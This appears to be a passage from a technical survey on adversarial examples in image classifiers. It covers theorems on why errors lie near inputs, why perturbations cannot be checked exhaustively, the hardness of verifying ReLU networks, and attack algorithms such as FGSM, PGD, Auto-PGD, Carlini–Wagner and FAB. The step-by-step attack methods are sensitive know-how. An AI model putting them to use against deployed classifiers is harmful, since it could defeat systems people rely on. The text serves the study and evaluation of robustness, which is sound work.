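With $\sigma = 0.1$ and a 1% error rate, the nearest error is 0.23 away. The dimension does not appear in the formula because only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary can cause an error, and that part has a standard deviation of 0.1 in any dimension. The total length of the noise grows with dimension, reaching about 5.54 in the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image, but nearly all of it is in directions that do not affect the classification. An attacker who moves only towards the boundary can cause an error with a change about 24 times shorter.

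Neural networks have curved boundaries, so Ford and colleagues tested whether the linear formula still works for them. For each test image, they found the noise level at which a network misclassified 1% of noisy copies, then used an attack to look for the nearest error. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the distances to these errors were mostly close to what the formula predicts from the noise level. The adversarially trained network departed furthest from the prediction, with errors farther away than its performance in noise implied.

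The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality extends part of this to every classifier. If a model errs on a share $\mu$ of the noisy copies of an image, with $\mu$ below one half, then at least half of those copies are within $-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ of an error. A 1% error rate at $\sigma = 0.1$ therefore means that at least half of the noisy copies are within 0.23 of an error. The inequality does not give this guarantee for the clean image, because the errors could surround it at a greater distance.

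Noise tests are more useful for exposing fragility than for ruling it out. In one of Ford and colleagues' examples, an ImageNet network classified 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda photograph as a miniature poodle. From this rate, the linear formula predicts a "poodle" error at a distance of 0.246, and an attack aimed at that class found one at 0.189. When the attack could aim at any class, it found an image labelled an indri, a kind of lemur, at a distance of only 0.024, so estimating the safe distance from the rate of poodle errors would have given a figure about ten times too large.

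### Does high dimension make adversarial examples inevitable?

The sphere bound is an example of concentration of measure. In many high-dimensional spaces, any set that holds half the probability is close to nearly all of the rest. On the 500-dimensional sphere, for example, all but about 0.003% of points lie within 0.2 of any region that covers half the sphere. Several researchers have used this fact to argue that robust classifiers may be impossible.

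Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, extended the argument from spheres to every concentrated space. They showed that if a classifier has an error rate of, say, 1%, small changes can turn nearly all inputs into errors. In a concentrated space, more than 99% of inputs lie within some small distance $b$ of any set that holds at least half of the probability. The points more than $b$ from every error therefore cannot hold more than half of the probability, because the inputs within $b$ of them would then include some errors. So the points within $b$ of an error hold at least half, and more than 99% of inputs lie within $2b$ of an error.

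The required change is small compared with the input. If a classifier is wrong on 1% of random 10,000-bit strings, flipping about 120 bits of a typical string is enough to reach an error. The theorem uses the error-region definition, so it does not apply to a perfect classifier.

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, removed that exception by comparing the model's answer with the original label. Their setting is closer to real images. With $n$ pixel values scaled between 0 and 1, every image is a point in an $n$-dimensional cube of volume 1. Take any class to which the classifier assigns at most half of the cube, and draw a random image from that class. For an L2 budget $\varepsilon$, the probability that the model misclassifies the image or that it has an adversarial example is at least

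$$1 - U\,\frac{e^{-\pi\varepsilon^2}}{2\pi\varepsilon}.$$

This version corrects a typing error that Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found in the published statement. $U$ is the class's highest density anywhere in the cube. If the class is spread evenly over the cube, $U = 1$, and a budget of $\varepsilon = 1$ gives a probability of at least 99.3%. A change of size 1 is small in the 3,072 dimensions of CIFAR-10, where opposite corners of the cube are 55 apart.

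But an evenly spread class would consist of random static. Neighbouring pixels in photographs tend to have similar values, which confines real images to a small part of the cube and makes $U$ very large. If $U$ is large enough, the expression falls below zero and guarantees nothing. The formula also gives no guarantee at the usual L-infinity budget of 8/255, even when $U = 1$, although Shafahi and colleagues have a sharper version that can be informative for classes that occupy only a tiny part of the cube.

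Shafahi and colleagues also showed that adding pixels does not by itself make robustness harder to achieve. They enlarged MNIST digits by replacing each pixel with a square block of identical pixels. Doubling the width and height doubles the L2 length of every image, and they proved that it also exactly doubles the budget at which adversarial examples become unavoidable. Adversarially trained classifiers behaved as the theory predicts, but ordinarily trained ones became more fragile on the enlarged digits, which the researchers attribute to weak training. They conclude that the question in their title is "ill-posed", because the limit on robustness depends on the data, the budget and the way of measuring distance.

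### When a robust classifier can exist

Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, proved that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class is localized, meaning that nearly all of its probability lies in a region whose volume shrinks exponentially as the dimension grows. (They call such a class "concentrated", which is different from concentration of measure.) Localization alone is not enough, because two classes could occupy the same small region. If the classes are also well separated, a robust classifier exists, because it can assign each class its own region plus a margin around it.

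In one of their examples, the first class lies within 0.1 of a fixed point on a sphere, and the second class is spread evenly over the rest. The first class's density grows without limit towards the point, so Shafahi and colleagues' theorem guarantees nothing. In 500 dimensions, almost all of the second class is about a quarter-turn from the point, a distance of 1.57 along the surface. A single flat cut 0.8 from the point therefore separates the classes robustly, with nearly every input of either class at least 0.6 from the boundary.

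This result is compatible with the earlier theorems, which apply to spread-out classes. Pal and colleagues prove only that a robust classifier exists, and training may not find it. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, likewise reads the sphere result as a warning about geometry, not as proof that robustness on real images is impossible. He also describes learning problems in which a robust classifier exists and the data suffice to identify it, but no efficient algorithm of a certain broad type can find it.

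### How concentrated are real images?

Gilmer and colleagues had already found that MNIST does not behave like their spheres. They constructed a hypothetical error set that covers 1% of the digits but whose mean L2 distance from the digits is 6.59. An ordinary network with a 0.7% error rate had errors at a mean distance of 1.3. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network had a 1.4% error rate, but the nearest errors that attacks found were about 5.0 away. So on MNIST, unlike on the spheres, a model can become much more robust without becoming more accurate.

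Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, turned this kind of check into a general method. They searched for an error set of a given size that an attacker could reach from as few images as possible. Any set found this way proves that concentration alone does not force robust accuracy below a certain level. They concluded that concentration is not the only reason image classifiers are fragile.

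Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under $\ell_p$-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, got much stronger results by searching only for error sets with a flat boundary. On CIFAR-10 they found a set that contains 5.2% of the images, and only 6.3% are in the set or can be moved into it by changes of up to 8/255. Concentration therefore does not rule out a classifier with about 95% held-out accuracy and more than 93% robust accuracy, whereas the best model on RobustBench has 73.71% robust accuracy. The two robust figures are not strictly comparable, because the paper uses the true label of the altered image, while RobustBench uses the original label.

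Nobody knows how to build their classifier, though. It is defined only mathematically, as a rule that gives the true label everywhere outside the chosen set and a wrong label inside it. Prescott and colleagues note that such a rule may not be learnable from data.

### Larger images and smaller changes

CIFAR-10 and MNIST images are tiny, so these measurements don't show what happens at realistic resolutions. In June 2026, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues studied this with three collections of larger pictures: vegetable seeds of 15 kinds, photographs of 30 dishes, and AI-generated images that the model had to match to one of ten generators. They shrank every picture to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels on a side to vary the dimension without changing the subject. For each collection and size, they trained four network designs, each once without a defence and once with each of three defences, making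 192 networks in total.

First they measured how localized the classes were by fitting a box around each class and calculating the box's volume. For the food photographs at 32 × 32 pixels, their average result corresponds to a volume of about $10^{-1094}$, where the whole cube has volume 1. At 96 × 96 pixels, the volume was even smaller, including relative to the number of dimensions.

With classes this localized, Shafahi and colleagues' bound falls far below zero for any realistic attack. At 32 × 32 pixels, it is informative only if the attacker can change pixel values by about half of their full range, which is enough to turn any picture into a plain gray square. The volume estimates are rough. The method needs more images than dimensions, so the researchers who estimated the volumes produced tens of thousands of flipped, rotated and cropped copies of a few hundred originals per class,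 and they did not measure sizes above 96 × 96. But the estimate would have to be wrong by about a thousand orders of magnitude for the bound to be informative about realistic attacks. The researchers also could not measure whether the classes are well separated, so their result doesn't show that a robust classifier exists.

The researchers then attacked all the networks at the four main sizes and recorded the smallest successful change they could find for each image, measured as mean squared error (the average of the squared changes to the pixel values). For the most robust network at each size, the mean squared error needed to fool it on 90% of the images it had classified correctly fell as resolution rose. Between 64 and 400 pixels, it fell about sixfold for the food photographs and more than twentyfold for the AI-generated images. Attacks that aimed at a particular wrong class needed somewhat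 larger changes, but these also shrank with resolution. The networks for larger images typically had higher held-out accuracy, so ranking the networks by accuracy on unaltered test images would have placed the more fragile ones higher.

Whether the attacks became easier depends on how we measure the change to the image. For the food photographs, the typical change per pixel value fell from about 4.5 to 1.9 levels out of 255. But the larger images have 39 times as many pixels, so the L2 length of the change rose from about 2.0 to 5.2. The per-pixel figure is the fairer comparison because L2 length grows with image size. If the larger pictures were enlarged copies of the small ones, Shafahi and colleagues' result on enlarged digits would put the equivalent L2 length at 12.3, compared with the 5.2 measured.

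Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the growing fragility comes from how geometry and data interact or from the design of the networks. Extra pixels alone do not make it unavoidable. A classifier for large images could average each block of pixels to get a small image, then apply a model trained on small images made the same way. Averaging never increases the mean squared error of a change, so this classifier would withstand at least as large a change per pixel as the small-image model. It would also have that model's lower held-out accuracy, because averaging discards the fine detail that larger images add.

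## How many perturbed inputs are there, and why can they not all be checked?

Errors lie close to most inputs, but a tester still has to find them. The most direct way would be to run the model on every altered version of an image that the threat model allows. Image files store pixel values as whole numbers from 0 to 255, so the number of altered versions is finite and we can count them.

A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values in total. An L-infinity budget of 8/255 lets the attacker move each value by up to 8 levels in either direction, so each has up to 17 possible levels (fewer if it starts near 0 or 255). The attacker can change each value independently, so one image has up to $17^{3072} \approx 10^{3780}$ variants. ImageNet classifiers usually take 224 × 224 pixel images, which have 150,528 values, and a budget of 4/255 allows up to 9 levels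 for each.

| What the attacker may change | Variants of one image | Time to check them at a million per second |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One CIFAR-10 pixel, to any colour | $1.7 \times 10^{10}$ | 5 hours |
| Two CIFAR-10 pixels, to any colours | $1.5 \times 10^{20}$ | 5 million years |
| Every CIFAR-10 value, by up to 1/255 | $10^{1466}$ | $10^{1452}$ years |
| Every CIFAR-10 value, by up to 8/255 | $10^{3780}$ | $10^{3766}$ years |
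| Every ImageNet value, by up to 4/255 | $10^{143,640}$ | $10^{143,627}$ years |

Only the one-pixel attack is feasible to check exhaustively. The attacker can change any one of 1,024 pixels to any of about 16.8 million colours. Checking every such change to all 10,000 test images would take more than five years at this speed, or a few weeks on a hundred such machines, and would give the exact robust accuracy against one-pixel changes. Allowing a second pixel multiplies the work by more than eight billion.

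Faster hardware would not make it practical to check every input in the last three rows. Even if checking an image took only one operation, the $10^{30}$ operations in Bartoldson and colleagues' extrapolation would cover just one in $10^{3750}$ of the CIFAR-10 variants at 8/255. A coarser search is also impractical, because trying only the two extreme shifts for each value, 8 levels up or down, still leaves $2^{3072} \approx 10^{925}$ combinations.

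### Why random sampling fails

Checking a random sample of the variants instead would not rule out adversarial examples. If the model classifies a million random variants of one image correctly, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that it misclassifies fewer than about 3 in a million of all the variants. But 3 millionths of $10^{3780}$ is still about $10^{3774}$, so that many variants could be adversarial.

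A linear model shows how much less a random perturbation changes the score than the worst perturbation does. Suppose the score is a weighted sum of $d$ input values, with weights $w_1, \dots, w_d$ drawn from a standard normal distribution. A perturbation $\delta$ changes the score by $\sum_i w_i \delta_i$.

If the tester tosses a coin for each value and shifts it up or down by $\varepsilon$, the positive and negative terms mostly cancel. The change in the score averages zero, with a standard deviation of about $\varepsilon\sqrt{d}$. An attacker who knows the weights shifts each value in the direction of its weight's sign, so every term is positive and the change is $\varepsilon \sum_i |w_i|$. The average size of a standard normal value is $\sqrt{2/\pi} \approx 0.80$, which makes this sum about $\varepsilon d\sqrt{2/\pi}$. Dividing by the standard deviation of the random change gives

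$$\frac{\varepsilon d \sqrt{2/\pi}}{\varepsilon\sqrt{d}} = \sqrt{\frac{2d}{\pi}}.$$

The perturbation budget cancels out of this comparison, so only the number of input values matters. The best perturbation moves the score by 44 times the standard deviation of the change from random perturbations for a CIFAR-10 image, and by 310 times for an ImageNet image. If the tester draws each shift uniformly at random from all 17 levels, random perturbations change the score less, and the CIFAR-10 figure rises to 72.

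An attacker rarely needs the best perturbation. Suppose a quarter of the maximum effect, or 11 standard deviations, is enough to change the model's answer on a CIFAR-10 image. A random combination of extreme shifts achieves this with a probability of roughly $10^{-28}$. More than $10^{890}$ combinations would work, but a tester trying a million random ones per second would wait hundreds of trillions of years on average to find one.

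Image classifiers show the same gap between random and chosen changes, even though they aren't linear and their weights aren't random. Szegedy and colleagues found this gap in their digit network.

### When a huge set is easy to search

A very large perturbation set can still be easy to search. In the linear example, the attacker finds the worst of $10^{3780}$ perturbations by looking at the signs of 3,072 weights. Similarly, Wurm (2024) proves in *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* that an algorithm can decide in polynomial time whether a network built only from linear units is robust within an L-infinity or L1 budget. Polynomial time means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem.

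Practical networks also contain nonlinear units, commonly ReLUs, which compute $\max(0, z)$. A ReLU is "on" when $z$ is positive and outputs $z$; otherwise it is "off" and outputs 0. Once we fix which units are on and which are off, everything else in the network is linear. Searching for an allowed input that gives a wrong answer is then a linear program, a system of linear inequalities that algorithms can solve in polynomial time.

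A network with $k$ ReLU units has $2^k$ on/off patterns, so solving $2^k$ linear programs, one per pattern, determines whether any variant of the image is misclassified. A network with 10 units needs only 1,024 programs. If none has a solution, the network classifies all $10^{3780}$ variants correctly.

But each additional unit doubles the number of patterns. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, studied networks for a prototype system that warns unmanned aircraft of possible collisions. Each network is tiny by today's standards, with 300 ReLU units, but has $2^{300}$, or about $2 \times 10^{90}$, patterns.

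### A network built from a logic puzzle

Katz and colleagues also gave a reason to expect that no algorithm can always avoid this growth. They showed that it is NP-complete to decide whether a ReLU network has an input within given limits that produces an output within given limits. A robustness test is a problem of this kind, in which the input limits are the perturbation set and the output condition is a wrong answer.

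NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which every "yes" answer has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. A problem is NP-complete if it is in NP and a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every other NP problem. Most computer scientists believe that no NP-complete problem has a polynomial-time algorithm, a conjecture known as P ≠ NP.

The proof turns any instance of 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem, into a network. A 3-SAT instance has variables that can be true or false and clauses such as "A or B or not C". The question is whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes every clause true. The construction has four steps:

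1. Give the network one input between 0 and 1 for each variable, where 0 means false and 1 means true.
2. Compute "not C" as $1 - C$.
3. For each clause with terms $q_1, q_2, q_3$, compute $1 - \max(0,\, 1 - q_1 - q_2 - q_3)$. This is 0 if all three terms are false and 1 if at least one is true. The ReLU ensures that a clause with two or three true terms doesn't count for more than one.
4. Add up the results. With $m$ clauses, the total is $m$ only if every clause is true.

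If the inputs can only be 0 or 1, some input gives a total of $m$ if and only if the 3-SAT instance has a solution. With $v$ variables, the candidate solutions are the $2^v$ corners of the input box. An algorithm that, given any network of this type, could quickly decide whether such an input exists would also solve every 3-SAT instance quickly.

The reduction has to exclude inputs strictly between 0 and 1. If every input is ½, the terms of each clause add up to 1.5, so every clause counts as true even if the instance has no solution. Katz and colleagues added units meant to exclude such inputs, but Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, found that these units accepted every value from 0 to 1. Sälzer and Lange instead used two ReLU units to compute $|x - ½|$, which equals ½ only when $x$ is 0 or 1. Katz and colleagues later published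 their own repair.

Sälzer and Lange also corrected the proof that the problem is in NP. Katz and colleagues had used the bad input itself as the certificate, without showing that it could always be written with a reasonable number of digits. The on/off pattern works as a certificate because anyone who has it can find a bad input by solving one linear program. Wurm used the same idea for robustness within L-infinity and L1 budgets. The idea doesn't work for L2 budgets, because Euclidean length isn't linear.

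All of this assumes that P ≠ NP, which nobody has proved. In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue about computing polynomials with additions and multiplications. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, explains that researchers have regarded VP ≠ VNP as a "warmup" to P ≠ NP since the late 1970s.

### Shallow, narrow and noisy networks

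The problem might still be easy for simpler networks. Sälzer and Lange showed that one hidden layer and one output are enough to make it NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP. Their network computes

$$\sum_{i=1}^{v} \left|x_i - \tfrac{1}{2}\right| \;-\; \sum_{j=1}^{m} \max(0,\, 1 - q_{j1} - q_{j2} - q_{j3}),$$

where $q_{j1}, q_{j2}, q_{j3}$ are the terms of clause $j$. The first sum reaches its maximum of $v/2$ only when every input is 0 or 1, and the second sum then subtracts 1 for each false clause. The output therefore reaches $v/2$ only at a solution.

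We can turn this network into a classifier that returns "yes" if the output is at least $v/2$ and "no" otherwise. At the centre of the box, where every input is ½, the output is 0, so the classifier returns "no". The classifier is robust at that point to changes of up to ½ per input exactly when the 3-SAT instance has no solution.

Verification remains hard with a smaller budget. Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024) proved in *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks* that verifying networks with one hidden layer and one output is hard for any set of allowed inputs that contains a small ball. This result also assumes P ≠ NP.

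Many of the $2^k$ patterns may never occur. Each pattern that does occur corresponds to a region of the input space where the network is linear. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) notes that with $d$ inputs and $h$ hidden layers of $n$ units, the number of regions grows at most in proportion to $n^{hd}$. The collision-avoidance networks have five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 units, so $n^{hd}$ is $50^{30}$, or about $10^{51}$. That is far below $10^{90}$ but still far too many to check one by one.

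The same paper shows that going through the regions one by one is essentially the best general method. The proof assumes the exponential time hypothesis, which says that the time needed to solve 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number of variables. This is a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, which would still allow algorithms that are slower than polynomial but much faster than exponential.

The problem is also hard for narrow networks. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and Wurm, 2026) proves that it is NP-complete for ReLU networks with only four units per layer, if they can have many layers, so again no polynomial-time algorithm exists if P ≠ NP. With six units per layer, a version of the problem that tolerates small errors in the output is NP-complete for the usual smooth alternatives to the ReLU. The proofs don't cover attention, the central operation in transformers. If a ReLU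 block four units wide can be repeated without limit, no algorithm can decide the question for every block. This last result needs no unproved assumption.

High input dimension isn't necessary for hardness either. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper from October, proved NP-completeness for networks of the same width with a single input between 0 and 1. The proof encodes the 3-SAT variables as base-4 digits of that input, with 1 for true and 3 for false, and successive layers extract the digits one at a time. With one unit per layer, the problem can be solved in polynomial time, while widths of two and three remain open. The construction needs an input with as many digits as there are variables. A single pixel value has only 256 levels, so a tester could try them all.

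The networks in these proofs have carefully chosen weights, such as exactly 1 or −1, which training wouldn't produce. A little random noise in the weights might make verification easy. The simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs, offers a precedent. It can be very slow on specially constructed problems, but mathematicians explained its speed in practice by showing that it is fast on average after small random changes to any such problem.

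*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, July 2026) proves that noise doesn't help in this way. The proof starts from a version of 3-SAT in which either some assignment satisfies all $m$ clauses or every assignment leaves at least a tenth of them false. Telling these two cases apart is still NP-hard. Soltanalian constructed a one-hidden-layer network whose largest possible output is one third of the most clauses any assignment can satisfy. That output is $m/3$ in the first case and at most $0.3m$ in the second. The network counts as safe if its output never exceeds a threshold halfway between these two values.

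Soltanalian then added normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of about 0.0005 to every weight, all of which originally lie between −1 and 1. The total effect of the noise and the gap between the two cases both grow with $m$, but the gap is larger. The noise changes the correct answer with a probability of at most $e^{-m/8}$, which is below 0.04% for the smallest network in the proof and shrinks rapidly for larger ones. A verifier that was fast on average for noisy versions of every network could therefore solve 3-SAT.

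This proof assumes that NP is not contained in BPP, the class of problems that a randomized algorithm can solve in polynomial time with a small chance of error. That assumption implies P ≠ NP.

### Finding one error and ruling out all of them

These theorems are about the worst network that someone could construct. Ordinary networks can still be easy to attack, as the ordinary classifier on RobustBench shows. An attacker can use the gradient to choose which way to shift each value, much like the signs of the weights in the linear example. The attacker also needs to find only one adversarial example, out of what may be a huge number, and can confirm it by running the model once.

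Showing that no adversarial example exists is harder than showing that one does. Bournez, Cohen and Wurm show that deciding whether a network has no adversarial examples is coNP-complete, which means that the opposite question, whether it has at least one, is NP-complete. If NP and coNP are different classes, as most researchers believe, then some robust networks have no short proof of their robustness.

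Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) explain in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* that a complete verifier, which always reaches an answer given enough time, can need exponential time in the worst case. Incomplete verifiers run in polynomial time but may return "unknown".

Robustness can still be proved in some cases, even though verification is hard in the worst case. Katz and colleagues proved that small perturbations around certain inputs could not change the advice of their collision-avoidance networks, despite the $2^{300}$ patterns. Their algorithm could ignore many of the ReLU units, which made the search space at least ten times smaller. Soltanalian's theorem also doesn't rule out fast verification of special kinds of network, such as those with few inputs or those in which the allowed perturbations can switch only a few units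 on or off.

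## How do attack algorithms search for a perturbation that works?

Most perturbation sets are too large to check one input at a time, so an attack needs to know which changes bring the model closer to an error. A classifier with three inputs shows where that information comes from. It computes the score

$$s(x) = 2x_1 - x_2 + 3x_3 - 1$$

and answers "yes" if the score is positive and "no" otherwise. For the input (0.4, 0.5, 0.3), the score is 0.8 − 0.5 + 0.9 − 1 = 0.2, so the answer is "yes". Suppose this answer is correct and an attacker may move each value by up to 0.05.

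To lower the score, the attacker decreases $x_1$ and $x_3$, which have positive weights, and increases $x_2$, which has a negative weight. The new input is (0.35, 0.55, 0.25). Its score is 0.7 − 0.55 + 0.75 − 1 = −0.1, so the answer changes to "no".

The score fell by 0.05 × (2 + 1 + 3) = 0.3, and no other change within the budget lowers it further. The smallest L-infinity budget that can flip the answer is therefore 0.2/6, or about 0.033. With a budget of 0.03 the attack would fail, and that would prove the classifier is robust at this input within that budget. The failure would be proof only because the classifier is linear, which lets the attacker calculate the worst perturbation exactly.

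### One step: the sign method

A neural network has no single list of weights to read off, but close to any given input it behaves roughly like a linear model. If $g$ is the gradient of the loss $L$ with respect to the input, then for a small change $\delta$

$$L(x+\delta) \approx L(x) + \sum_i g_i \delta_i.$$

The gradient now plays the part of the weights. The attacker wants to raise the loss, so within an L-infinity budget $\varepsilon$ the best choice is to move every value by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its gradient's sign:

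$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced this "fast gradient sign method" in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. It takes little compute because one forward pass computes the loss and one backward pass computes the gradient for every pixel.

On the three-input classifier, the method gives exactly the perturbation worked out by hand. Goodfellow and colleagues tried it on a linear classifier that distinguishes handwritten 3s from 7s. With pixel values between 0 and 1 and $\varepsilon = 0.25$, the error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%. A neural network that classifies all ten digits misclassified 89.4% of the images altered by the method.

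For neural networks, though, the linear formula is only an approximation. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that an image and its altered version usually lie in different linear regions of the network, and that the network was less linear in the direction of the sign method's step than in random directions. The gradient at the original image can therefore be a poor guide by the end of a full-sized step, which is a reason to take smaller steps and recompute the gradient after each one.

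### Many steps: projected gradient descent

Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the gradient step and keeps the result inside the perturbation set. For an L-infinity budget, one step is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big),$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi$ replaces a point outside the set with the nearest point inside it. The whole attack runs as follows:

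1. Start at the original image or at a random point in the perturbation set.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point.
3. Move every value by $\alpha$ in the direction of its gradient's sign. For an L2 budget, move along the gradient itself.
4. Project the result back into the set. For an L-infinity budget, this means cutting back any value that is more than $\varepsilon$ from the original or outside the valid pixel range.
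5. Stop if the model is wrong. Otherwise return to step 2, until the allotted number of steps runs out.
6. If the attack has not succeeded, start again from another random point.

On the three-input classifier with $\alpha = 0.02$, each step lowers the score by 0.12. The score goes from 0.2 to 0.08 and then to −0.04, so the attack succeeds after two steps. A third step would put each input 0.06 from its original value. Projection would reduce that distance to 0.05, where the score is −0.1 as before.

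More steps and more starting points make the attack stronger. Mądry and colleagues attacked their adversarially trained digit classifier, which had 98.8% held-out accuracy, with a budget of 0.3:

| Attack on the digit classifier | Remaining accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Sign method | 95.6% |
| PGD, 40 steps | 93.2% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 91.8% |
| PGD, 40 steps from each of 20 starts | 90.4% |
| PGD, 100 steps from each of 20 starts | 89.3% |

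All five figures describe the same classifier, and the lowest is the best estimate of its robust accuracy.

Restarts help because the loss has many local maxima, points from which every small step lowers it. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starts on each of several images. The runs ended at widely separated points, but for each image the final losses were nearly the same, with no outliers. They conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would find much higher maxima, though they acknowledged that isolated higher ones could exist.

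PGD's results also depend on the step size. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced Auto-PGD (APGD), which replaces the fixed step size with one that adjusts automatically. The step size starts at $2\varepsilon$, large enough to cross the whole perturbation set. In a run of 100 steps, APGD checks its progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if neither the step size nor the best loss has changed since then. After halving, it continues from the best point so far.

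Croce and Hein compared APGD with six versions of PGD on 43 models. With the cross-entropy loss, APGD beat the best of the six on 32 models. Most of the exceptions had gradient masking, meaning their gradients are of little use to an attack even though adversarial examples exist.

### Which loss to raise

The attacker wants a wrong answer, but whether an answer is wrong has no useful gradient, because a small change to the input usually doesn't change the answer. Attacks therefore increase a loss that changes smoothly with the input, and some losses guide the search much better than others.

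A classifier computes a number $z_i$, called a logit, for each class $i$, and picks the class with the largest. To get probabilities, it divides each $e^{z_i}$ by the sum over all classes. Three losses for an image with correct class $y$ are common:

- Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, is $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability of the correct class.
- The margin loss is $\max_{i \neq y} z_i - z_y$, which is positive exactly when another class beats the correct one.
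- The difference of logits ratio (DLR) divides the margin loss by the gap between the largest and third-largest logits.

Suppose the logits are 10 for the correct class and 6 and 2 for two others. The probability of the correct class is about 98%, the margin loss is −4, and the DLR is −4/8 = −0.5. If all the logits are multiplied by 100, the model still predicts the same classes, but the probability of an error drops to about $10^{-174}$. The cross-entropy gradient is a sum of terms that shrink with this probability, so a computer rounds it to zero and PGD has no direction to follow. The margin loss becomes −400 but still has a usable gradient, and the DLR stays at −0.5.

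Croce and Hein found that almost every entry of the cross-entropy gradient was zero in a CIFAR-10 model by Atzmon and colleagues, and PGD found few adversarial examples until they divided the logits by a constant. The gap between weaker and stronger attacks was even larger for a model by Pang and colleagues with 93.52% held-out accuracy. APGD with cross-entropy reduced its accuracy only to 89.48%, which would have been a record, while APGD with the DLR loss and five random starts reduced it to 0.49%.

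These are extreme cases, but the choice of loss also mattered more than the step-size rule on average. Across the 43 models, switching from cross-entropy to the DLR loss lowered the average accuracy under attack by 4 to 5 points, while switching from the best fixed-step PGD to APGD lowered it by only 1 or 2 points.

Aiming at particular wrong classes also helps. An untargeted attack tends to move toward whichever wrong class is currently closest, and it may fail to reach an error that way. A targeted attack tries several wrong classes in turn and counts any error as a success. Croce and Hein targeted the nine wrong classes with the highest logits on the original image. This gave a lower robust accuracy for 35 of 36 models for colour images. For one model by Kim and Wang, it fell from 48.41% to 35.93%.

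### Finding the smallest perturbation

PGD tests one budget at a time. A minimum-norm attack looks for the smallest perturbation that causes an error, so a single run on each test image gives an estimate for every budget. The estimated robust accuracy at $\varepsilon$ is the share of images for which the smallest perturbation found to cause an error is larger than $\varepsilon$.

For the three-input classifier, the exact L2 distance to the boundary is the score divided by the length of the weight vector, or $0.2/\sqrt{14} \approx 0.053$. In the L1 norm, the smallest attack changes only $x_3$, the value with the largest weight, lowering it by just over 0.2/3, or about 0.067.

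Networks have no such formula. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, turned the problem into one that gradient descent can handle. To make the model choose a wrong class $t$, their L2 attack minimises

$$\|\delta\|_2^2 + c \cdot \max\Big(\max_{i \neq t} z_i(x+\delta) - z_t(x+\delta),\; 0\Big).$$

The left-hand term keeps the change small. The other term is positive while class $t$ scores below any other class, and zero otherwise. If the constant $c$ is too small, the attack stays near the original image and fails, and if it is too large, the attack reaches class $t$ with a bigger change than necessary. To find the best value, Carlini and Wagner tried 20 values of $c$ with 10,000 steps of descent each, a total of 200,000 steps for one image and one target. Most runs came close to their final result within 1,000 steps.

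They also compared seven ways of writing the term that $c$ multiplies. On MNIST, four versions always found an adversarial example. Of these, the cross-entropy version needed the largest changes, with an average L2 change of 4.35 for a randomly chosen target, compared with 3.47 for the margin version above. The gradient of the cross-entropy version was about a millionth near the original image and about a half near the adversarial example, so no single $c$ suited the whole search.

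Image files store pixel values as whole numbers, so rounding can undo an attack that relies on very small perturbations. Carlini and Wagner rounded every result and, when rounding undid the attack, repaired it by adjusting one pixel value at a time. Their attacks succeeded against defensive distillation on every image they tried, although that defence had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%.

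FAB (fast adaptive boundary) is a faster minimum-norm attack. It treats the boundary between two classes as flat near the current point, which reduces the problem to the kind of calculation that worked for the three-input classifier. Because the real boundary is curved, it then moves towards the solution and repeats the calculation there. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) reports that FAB works for L1, L2 and L-infinity distances and needs little computation.

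### Searching without gradients

A black-box attacker sees the model's outputs but not its gradients. If the outputs include a score for each class, the attacker can make a small random change to the input, check whether the score of the correct class falls relative to the others, and keep the change if it does.

Changing one input value at a time and observing the score is far more efficient than drawing complete perturbations at random. For a linear model of CIFAR-10 images, each change reveals the sign of that value's weight, so an attacker can find the worst perturbation with 3,072 trials, one per value.

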